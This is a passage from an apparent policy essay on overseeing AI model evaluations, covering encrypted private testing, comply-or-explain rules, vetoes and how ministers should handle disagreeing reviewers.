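Outsiders can gather evidence about a public model's safeguards by using it, but they can't normally test a version without safeguards. They may also want to keep their questions secret from the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system that uses encryption to run a private test on a private model without showing either side the other's secrets. The system has worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google DeepMind model, with a private safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons and a set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Long tests with many tools, such as Zero Energy, would probably be harder to run this way. Still, a government could require developers to accept a few of these private tests a year from approved challengers.

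### Comply or explain, or a veto

A challenge or dissent has little value if the minister can ignore it. A comply-or-explain rule would at least make the minister give reasons. The European Commission must follow a similar rule when it licenses medicines. It can depart from the European Medicines Agency's advice, but it must attach a detailed explanation if it does. British ministers must likewise publish their reasons if they set a limit on greenhouse gas emissions that differs from the one their independent advisers recommended.

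The rule's weakness is that an explanation can be empty. Since the 1990s, British listed companies have had to follow a governance code or explain why they haven't, and regulators have often complained that the explanations are vague and formulaic. An AI rule should require the minister to name the finding being rejected, the evidence against it and the date of the next review. Secret evidence could go to the legislative committee that sees the classified annexes. Such a rule would have required American officials to explain why they banned Fable even though their own evaluator, by Anthropic's account, thought well of its safeguards.

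A binding veto would stop a minister from ignoring a warning. It would also let technical staff decide how much danger a country should accept, which is a political question, and they would base that decision on tests with unknown error rates. A veto would also give politicians and developers more reason to control who runs the evaluation body. The White House removed the head of CAISI after four days even though the centre had no veto.

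The two-week hold is a temporary veto that avoids much of this if the minister has to publish reasons for lifting it. For models whose weights the developer plans to publish, the law could also require the legislative committee's consent.

Publishing a disagreement can let politicians and others pick whichever answer they like, which is why some people object to it. Campaigners against glyphosate cited IARC, for example, and its manufacturers cited EFSA. But politicians can also choose when the disagreement is hidden. American officials chose the CIA's theory of Iraq's aluminum tubes over the Energy Department's, and in September 2002 the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Her claim was easier to sustain because few members of the public knew of the dispute.

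A government can still make it harder for a minister to pick the verdict they prefer when two reviewers disagree. The reviewers should publish the facts they agree on before the points they dispute, so that a minister can't use a disagreement about one test to dismiss everything else. Each should state what result would change its conclusion. A minister who sides with one reviewer should have to explain why the other is wrong. The law should also name the third reviewer in advance, so that a minister can't read the first two verdicts and then search for someone who will give the answer they want.
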